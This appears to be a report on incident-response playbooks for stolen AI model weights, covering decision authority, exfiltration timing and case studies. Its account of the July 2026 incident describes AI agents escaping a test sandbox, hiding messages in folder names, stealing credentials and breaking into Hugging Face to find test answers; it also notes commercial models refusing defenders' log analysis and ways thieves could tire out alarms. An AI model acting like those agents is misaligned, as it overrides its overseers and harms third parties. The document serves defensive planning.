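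Government contacts, the employees whom the relevant agencies already know, shouldn't have to decide at night whether the company will report a theft. Nelson and colleagues recommend basing such notifications on criteria in the response plan and on management's approval. Managers can save time by approving certain reports in advance, such as reports of any confirmed theft of a dangerous model.

### What leading developers publish

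METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies on the risks of their most advanced models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies name several decision-makers, but mainly for training and releasing models.

Under the 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed its risks adequately and whether its plans can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The officer also reviews major contracts and handles reports that staff have broken the policy. The governance section doesn't give anyone the power to order containment after a theft. An earlier version committed the company to developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios, but that commitment is missing from the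 2026 list of governance measures.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) gives the chief executive, or a designee, the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but company leaders can act without it, so it can't block a decision by delaying. The board can reverse the leaders' decisions. If a severe risk develops quickly, the group can hold an urgent review while its chair works with the leaders on an immediate response. The framework sets no time limit for the review or the response.

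OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI's response teams can act to contain an incident, but the company doesn't publish who gives the order. An AI agent sending out its own weights could fall under both plans, so a developer with this arrangement needs a rule for choosing a single incident lead. One OpenAI company is responsible for complying with California's law and another, in Ireland, is responsible for the EU's code of practice, so someone would have to report for each after a theft.

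OpenAI lists multi-party approval for access to model weights among its current protections, and Anthropic (2026) includes it in a record of security plans from October 2024. Neither developer explains who can cut off that access in an emergency.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) contains the clearest published decision rule. If monitoring software finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The rule has a time limit and a cautious default, but three teams share the decision, and the default depends on someone answering the page.

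Named roles can also change quickly. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Two months earlier, the company had listed the Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to its governance framework. It is now rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A developer should check its playbook after every reorganisation, in case it assigns a decision to a role that no longer exists.

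Developers may have much clearer rules in private. They have some reason to keep them secret, because a thief who knew who approves an egress block could try to distract that person. But because of the secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has the authority to act at night.

### How long is there to decide?

The time available depends on how fast a thief can send the model out. Take a model with one trillion weights, slightly larger than the imaginary Model R. At 2 bytes per weight it takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The developer can work out the time left for a decision as follows:

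time to decide = (size ÷ connection speed) − time to detect − time to act

The table assumes that an alert goes off 120 minutes after the transfer starts and that cutting the connection takes 15 minutes.

| Connection speed | Time to send the model | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | About 27 minutes | None, because the transfer ends 93 minutes before the alert |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | About 132 minutes |
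| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | About 42 hours |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) shows that compression shortens all these transfers, so a team would have at most 132 minutes at one gigabit per second.

The team shouldn't plan to use all of that time, because the thief would have the whole model at the end of it. By the time of the alert, 900 gigabytes have already left, and another 7.5 gigabytes leave every minute. If the decision takes 10 minutes, the thief gets 54 per cent of the model before the connection closes. If it takes an hour, the thief gets 73 per cent. Following NIST's 2012 advice to wait perhaps 15 minutes for a colleague to reply before calling a manager would by itself let the thief take more than 110 gigabytes.

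Ten minutes is therefore a reasonable limit for blocking egress. It gives the team five minutes to reach the person in charge and five to reach a deputy, and it uses less than a tenth of the 132 minutes. The remaining time is a margin in case the alert comes late or the thief needs less than the full file.

A developer should repeat the calculation with its own figures. Managers would have time to meet and discuss the evidence at 100 megabits per second, but at 10 gigabits per second no human decision made after the alert could prevent the theft.

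### A decision table

The table is an example for a developer whose weight storage can send out data at one gigabit per second. The clock starts when someone first asks for a decision, or when investigators present evidence of a theft. The decider has the first half of the time to decide, and the deputy has the second half. If neither answers, the default takes effect.

| Decision | Decider | Deputy | Time limit | Default if nobody answers |
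|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a node | Security analyst on call | Cluster engineer on call | 10 minutes | Software isolates the node without restarting it |
| Block egress from weight storage | Security analyst on call | Incident lead | 10 minutes | Software blocks it |
| Freeze weight access | Incident lead | Head of security | 30 minutes | The weight keeper on call freezes it |
| Pause training | Incident lead, after trying to consult the research lead | Head of security | 60 minutes | Training continues if the other blocks are working; otherwise the cluster engineer pauses it |
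| Tell the government | General counsel | Head of compliance | 12 hours | The lawyer on call sends a short first report |
| Declare theft confirmed | Incident lead | Head of safety | 4 hours | The team acts as if the theft were confirmed but makes no public statement |
| Close the incident | An executive who took no part in the response | A board member | 14 days | The incident stays open |

The first four limits all fall within the 132 minutes. The on-call analyst gets the quickest decisions because they are already awake and looking at the evidence. Freezing weight access can take a little longer, since it disrupts many more people and the egress block should already have stopped the loss.

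Most of the defaults favour the mistake that is easier to correct. The default for pausing training is weaker because a pause is expensive. The incident lead should be able to pause training only for a limited time, such as 24 hours, and the company's leaders should decide on longer pauses. In 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. At the earlier figure of $480,000 a day for 10,000 accelerators, a two-week pause would cost $6.7 million.

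A twelve-hour limit for notifying the government is half the shortest deadline in the state laws. If two lawyers cannot be reached, an incomplete first report would be easier to defend than no report.

Any security analyst should be able to declare an incident. Withdrawing the declaration should require approval from both the incident lead and someone outside the security team. Restoring access should also require two people, so that an intruder with one stolen account can't undo the containment.

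### Advance authorisation and false alarms

Defaults like these work only if the company has authorised them beforehand. Written authority also helps people who do answer, because an analyst who expects blame for an unnecessary shutdown will hesitate.

People should still be able to choose containment actions themselves when software carries out some of them automatically, as Nelson and colleagues recommend. OpenAI already automates some of its containment, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. At one gigabit per second, stopping a transfer in 35 seconds instead of 15 minutes would keep about 108 gigabytes from being sent out. But stopping a model's output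 helps mainly against an AI agent that is sending out weights, because an intruder copying files from storage doesn't need the model to run.

The main objection to automatic cut-offs is that most alerts are false. Suppose the monitoring software raises ten false alerts a day, and each one blocks outbound traffic for half an hour until an analyst clears it. If the blocks didn't overlap, the developer would lose its outside connections for five hours a day. A narrower trigger could require both an alert and a large transfer to an unapproved address. If one in a hundred of the false alerts met that condition, the blocks would last about 18 hours a year, which most companies could tolerate.

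If the same trigger paused training instead, the idle accelerators would cost about $365,000 a year, and more if each pause also lost the work done since the last checkpoint. That is a good reason to automate egress blocks but have a person decide whether to pause training.

Attackers may also trigger a cut-off on purpose. A competitor or resentful employee could do so just to delay a training run. A thief could cause false alarms for weeks until tired staff raised the threshold, then start the real transfer. Or the thief could trigger a block in one data centre to draw responders away from another.

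These tricks make automatic cut-offs less attractive but don't justify removing them. A developer can limit the damage by having the software block only the suspicious connection at first, then widen the block if the traffic moves elsewhere. An analyst should review each automatic block within half an hour. Raising the threshold or switching off the trigger should require two people. Repeated false alarms from one source should start an investigation, because an intruder who can trigger alarms at will has probably already gained access to something.

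Cloud operators need similar limits if they may act without asking the developer. Someone could impersonate the developer, so the operator should verify identity by the agreed method even when a request seems urgent. If the operator can't reach anyone, it could isolate the affected machines for an hour and keep trying.

### Conflicts of interest

Almost everyone in the decision table has a stake in the outcome. The head of security may lose their job if the company confirms a theft. The chief executive may be about to raise money. A cloud operator may have caused the breach, and an outside forensic firm may earn more from a longer investigation. These interests could influence a close decision even when the people involved are honest.

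The developer can reduce the problem by having someone who isn't responsible for preventing theft decide whether a theft took place. For this reason, the table doesn't list the head of security as the decider or the deputy for confirming theft. If the incident lead normally reports to the head of security, they should report to someone else during the incident. Anyone who decides not to confirm a theft should send the board written reasons.

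Staff also need a way to disagree. Anthropic's system for reporting violations of its scaling policy is a useful model. It gives staff a choice of people to tell, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one board member receives it. A response team could use the same arrangement if it believed managers were ignoring evidence of a theft.

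Outside reviewers can help when nobody inside the company is neutral, but they may have interests of their own. Anthropic's conflict rules for reviewers of its risk reports bar the reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and the managers above them from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals also may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods for outside assessors.

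Similar rules would suit the forensic firm that confirms or rules out a theft. A complete ban on conflicts of interest may be impractical, because few firms understand both forensics and AI training, and many of those may already work for several developers. Disclosure is a more realistic minimum, and the developer should ask for it before signing the contract, because there will be no time to check once an incident has started.

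### When a decider is a suspect

An insider with the authority to order containment can also delay it. Suppose the storage logs show that someone used the incident lead's account to read every file of Model R. The incident lead may have stolen the weights, or a thief may have taken over the account, and investigators may need days to find out which.

The simplest rule is that anyone whose account appears in the evidence hands over their authority to a deputy until investigators clear them. Nobody has to make an accusation, because the rule depends only on whether the account appears. The deputy should work in a different team and have separate administrator rights, because an intruder who broke into one team's systems could have stolen all of its passwords.

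A guilty person who learned of the handover in advance could delete evidence, so the playbook should let two people, such as the general counsel and a named board member, transfer the authority without telling the suspect first. A weight keeper can then remove the suspect's access at the moment the suspect learns of the transfer. Nelson and colleagues recommend notifying human resources when malicious insider activity has occurred. It would be better to involve human resources before suspending anyone, because a mistaken suspension could harm an innocent employee and lead to a lawsuit.

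If the incident lead is a suspect, the deputy should also take charge of the investigation's records and check whether anyone has changed them. Nelson and colleagues note that the incident lead is often responsible for protecting these records, which may name people suspected of misconduct.

An attacker could exploit the handover rule by reading the weights with the best responder's stolen password, which would remove that person from the response. A review, perhaps within 24 hours, would limit the harm. Until then, the deputy can still ask the suspended person factual questions, such as how the alarms work, without sharing the team's plans.

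If the suspect is the chief executive, the board has to take over. OpenAI's board can reverse executives' decisions, but that power isn't enough during a theft if the response team can't reach any board members. The playbook should list phone numbers for one board member who can act alone for the first day and another who can step in if the first is also under suspicion.

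## What do real incidents and exercises show?

No company has published an account of using a playbook for stolen model weights in a real incident. The closest evidence comes from a 2026 break-in by AI agents that were looking for test answers. Two leaks of model weights and a theft of AI trade secrets from Google also show how parts of a response work.

### The public record of theft

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, and no developer appears to have announced one since. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no thefts have happened. A developer's own copy of a model keeps working after a theft, so the developer may not notice. A developer that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the laws in California and New York would seldom require it to report the theft.

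The record also depends on what counts as theft. In one case in 2023 and another in 2024, people with legitimate access to restricted models passed the weights on, and copies spread across the internet. Nobody had to break in, but both cases were weight compromises because the developers hadn't permitted the copying.

### The July 2026 break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, which asks AI agents to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI turned off its usual safety filters and ran the agents in an isolated environment, where they could install software only through an internal server called Artifactory. OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that the agents used a previously unknown flaw in that server to reach the internet. They then broke into the hosting company Hugging Face because they inferred that it might have the test's answers.

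The table shows the main events, mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What responders did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages on Artifactory and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's on-call staff traced the alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
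| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory after taking administrator control of it | OpenAI opened an incident, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again and found Hugging Face users' credentials | Neither company reports any response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face found the intrusion and cut network access |
| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it to the break-in at Hugging Face |

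Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It later published a technical timeline of about 17,600 recovered actions, in some 6,280 clusters, from 2.28 UTC on 9 July to 14.14 UTC on 13 July (quoted at length in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 44 per cent of the actions took place on Saturday 11 July.

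OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also came at weekends. Developers therefore have good reason to give weekend staff the same authority to act that weekday staff have.

### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with detecting the compromise. The company used language models to sort through security data, and the connections between several signals revealed the compromise. But according to noze's summary of the later timeline, several security tools had raised alerts during the attack, and nobody had connected them or raised their severity in time.

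These accounts are compatible if the connection came late. OpenAI's report dates the first theft of data from a Hugging Face server to 4.38 UTC on 11 July, so the agents were inside for about 58 hours. Within 13 hours of first running their own commands there, they had administrator or similar access to several clusters. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

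In conclusions quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company explains that detection was harder because thousands of failed attempts hid the route that worked. A patient thief copying a checkpoint might instead leave very few suspicious events to connect.

Hugging Face also needed AI to investigate. It first sent the attack logs to commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says this let it do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally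 also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

The switch worked, but the team had to improvise it during an emergency. A developer with its own models could face the same problem, because its own safety filters could block the same requests. It should test its chosen model on realistic attack logs in advance.

The agents had compressed and scrambled much of what they sent out. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the team recovered after reproducing the agents' key and decoding the logs. A company that replaced only the credentials that search found could have left most of the stolen ones working.

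Hugging Face closed the two routes the agents had used to run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had reached. It then began replacing others as a precaution. There is some outside evidence that this worked. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

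While trying to stop the attack, Hugging Face was also lucky enough to retrieve the agents' own logs from an outside machine the agents had taken over. The count of 17,600 actions comes from those logs, matched with the company's own records. A careful thief might leave no such logs, so a developer may not be able to reconstruct a theft in as much detail.

### Missed warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. One team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.

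Responders correctly traced the alert to ExploitGym and learned that agents were using Artifactory to move around the network. The on-call staff still advised on 27 June that OpenAI didn't need to stop the test. Knowing which job had caused the activity seems to have made it less alarming, even though nobody had authorised what the job was doing. Analysts could make the same mistake with weights if they treated a matching scheduler job as a full explanation for a suspicious read.

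The response on 5 July looked much more like standard practice. OpenAI took the compromised server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had used to become administrators. It rebuilt the server overnight and resumed testing on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route.

Rebuilding the server had removed the agents' messages and accounts, but the same models were still running. Some had trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. On 8 July the agents found a new way to leave messages, by hiding them in folder names. When the intruder is the company's own model, eradication also requires stopping that model or changing how it behaves.

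On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials. They left a copy, with instructions for using it, in storage that anyone on the network could read. The copy was still there on 19 July, when agents running a different model found it and made themselves administrators.

That day also shows how much an intruder can do between an alert and a decision. The alert came at 12.03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17.37. By 14.43, agents had read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring. They gained full control of a machine at 15.59 and created an administrator account at 16.48. If they had been sending out weights at one gigabit per second, they would have sent 2.5 terabytes in those five and a half hours, more than a whole uncompressed model with a trillion weights.

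OpenAI moved much faster once it understood the situation. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the models had used for messages. The company also blocked ExploitGym entirely and cut off most outbound traffic from the research environment.

### Locking down the model's own weights

OpenAI then took steps close to the freeze on weight access that a theft would require. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models responsible for most of the attack, and had locked down their weights. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing their encryption keys. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it.

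On 28 July, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day, it found and shut down a little-used checkpoint from the same family. The announcement may have been accurate, since it concerned one model and the checkpoint could have belonged to another. But OpenAI took nine days from identifying its models' involvement to shutting down the last known checkpoint in the family.

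This is the best public evidence for keeping a register of every copy of the weights. OpenAI had a strong reason to find these checkpoints and fully controlled its storage, but it still missed one at first. OpenAI doesn't explain why, so the cause may not have been a poor inventory. But after a theft, an overlooked copy could give a thief who still had access another chance to steal the model.

### The response against the SANS steps

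The table compares the two responses with the six SANS steps.

| SANS step | What worked | What failed or needed improvisation |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Hugging Face already used AI to sort alerts | Hugging Face had no tested model for analysing attacks; OpenAI lacked clear rules on who could stop a run |
| Identification | Security tools at both companies raised alerts | Hugging Face connected its alerts late; OpenAI underestimated several of its own |
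| Containment | Hugging Face cut network access; OpenAI eventually blocked the test everywhere | OpenAI had no quick way to stop one type of test across the company |
| Eradication | Both companies rebuilt machines and removed the agents' access | OpenAI left the models running after its first clean-up, and a stolen key stayed in open storage |
| Recovery | Hugging Face checked its published software against the expected hashes | OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were online again within about a day |
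| Lessons learned | Hugging Face published a detailed timeline 14 days after the attack ended | OpenAI's incident leaders didn't learn the significance of what staff had seen in May |

Ordinary methods worked best where the companies already knew what they were dealing with. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) similarly credits replacing credentials on a large scale, rebuilding machines instead of repairing them, and using AI to reconstruct events. A SANS panel concluded that nothing in the attack was new, though its members disagreed about how much the incident changes. If the panel is right about the attack, AI developers can reuse much of their existing response for the intrusion itself.

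Identification was the weakest step at both companies, mainly because people misjudged alerts or failed to connect them, so more alerts alone would not have solved the problem. The early July response also supports SANS's newer approach of repeating the steps, because OpenAI completed containment, eradication and recovery in about two days without establishing how far the problem extended.

OpenAI's planned changes mostly address identification and authority. They include severity levels that trigger escalation, clearer rules on who can pause or restart work, and tools to stop a whole class of tests at once. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That claim benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI used the incident to make the system better at recognising such behaviour.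 The system also wouldn't help against a human thief, because OpenAI can't read a human's reasoning.

### Limits as evidence about weight theft

The break-in shows much more about responding to intruders than about responding to stolen weights. Neither company reported that anyone had copied a frontier model's weights. The agents were looking for test answers, and Hugging Face found that the only customer content they accessed was in five datasets that seemed to contain such answers. The agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, according to OpenAI.

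The amount of data was small compared with a model. The largest file for which OpenAI gives a size was 731 megabytes, less than 0.5% of a compressed copy of the imaginary Model R. The incident therefore provides little evidence about whether alarms for large transfers would catch a theft of weights.

Unusually, OpenAI, which operated the attacking agents, also came forward. It could stop the agents, tell Hugging Face which credentials they held and begin removing files they had left on other companies' services. A thief or a foreign government would do none of this. Without OpenAI's help, Hugging Face might still not know who had attacked it or whether the attacker planned to use the stolen data.

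The agents also showed some restraint. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that every potentially destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud services used a setting that only simulates the action. An intruder trying to cover a theft might have deleted logs or damaged systems, which would have made recovery harder for both companies.

Most of the evidence comes from the two companies, which both have reputations to protect. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, separately studied the models' behaviour. These checks make the account of the attack more credible, but they aren't an independent assessment of how well each company responded.

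### What Meta and Mistral could do about leaked weights

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to approved researchers. About a week later, someone leaked the weights on the message board 4chan, posting a link that let anyone download them through BitTorrent, a system in which users copy files directly from one another.

Meta used copyright law to have a download tool removed from the code-sharing site GitHub. That made the weights slightly harder to find, but people could still share them over BitTorrent, which has no central server to shut down. Programmers soon adapted LLaMA to run on ordinary laptops. In July 2023, Meta released the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for most people to download, so the leaked models lost much of their exclusivity within five months of the leak.

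In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model leaked by an employee of an early customer. The copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a file's source. Mensch suggested that the uploader consider crediting Mistral, and didn't demand the model's removal.

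Neither Meta nor Mistral could get its weights back. Meta could slow down casual users, and Mistral could identify the kind of recipient responsible for the leak. A developer in Mistral's position might also stop sending models to that customer.

The consequences were mild because neither model was especially dangerous and both companies already favoured publishing weights. Mensch's relaxed response made sense for an old model, but it would be a poor example for a developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon. The leaks also became public almost immediately, whereas a thief who wanted to keep the weights private would avoid publicity.

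### An insider at Google

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows how long an insider can go unnoticed. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The stolen documents described the chips, data centres and software that Google uses to train AI models, but did not include model weights.

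According to the US Justice Department's 2024 indictment, Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Ding copied text into a note-taking program on a work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those. This helped Ding avoid immediate detection because the uploads no longer looked like Google's original files.

Google noticed another upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that the files were only a record of his work at Google, and signed a statement about deleting them. Later that month, after Ding resigned, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. Google then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was about 19 months old.

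The delay is a reason to keep access records for two years. If Google had deleted its records after one year, it would have lost evidence of many of the uploads. The interview also shows why a company shouldn't close an investigation just because an insider has given an explanation. If Google had searched the older records as soon as it noticed the December upload, it could have found the theft while Ding was still an employee.

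The indictment also says that while Ding was in China, another employee scanned his badge at a Google office to make it seem that he was working there. Investigators who check whether an engineer was present when someone read a checkpoint should therefore compare badge records with other evidence, such as video or the location of the engineer's login.

Weights would be harder to steal this way because a terabyte of numbers is too large to paste into a note-taking program. But an engineer with permission to read the weights could move them in small pieces over several months. Each day's total might look normal even if the pieces added up to a whole model, so an alarm that resets its count every day would miss the theft.

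### Exercises

Exercises could provide the missing evidence, since a company can simulate a theft without losing any weights. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their decisions as an organiser reveals new facts about an imaginary incident. The best-known public examples for AI come from CISA.

CISA held its first AI tabletop exercise in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Virginia, with more than 50 experts from governments and companies. A second exercise, held in September 2024 at Scale AI's San Francisco headquarters, simulated an AI security incident in the financial sector. CISA used what it learned to write a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies and governments can voluntarily share information about such incidents.

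These exercises seem to have been more useful for building contacts than for testing containment. CISA published little about how quickly participants made decisions or where they disagreed. A bank that uses an AI system also faces different choices from a developer trying to stop its weights from leaving the network.

No published exercise appears to have tested a playbook for weight theft. *AI Security Priorities* describes such exercises as work the field still has to do. AI developers may run them privately, but then outsiders can't learn from the results or check whether the playbooks work.

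A demanding exercise could draw on these incidents. The organisers could start it on a Sunday, with an alert that has a plausible but incomplete explanation, and make the usual AI tools refuse to analyse the logs. They could hide an extra checkpoint in the research environment to see whether anyone finds it. Finally, they could reveal that the intruder has already taken a copy of the weights, so that participants have to decide what to do after locking the intruder out.
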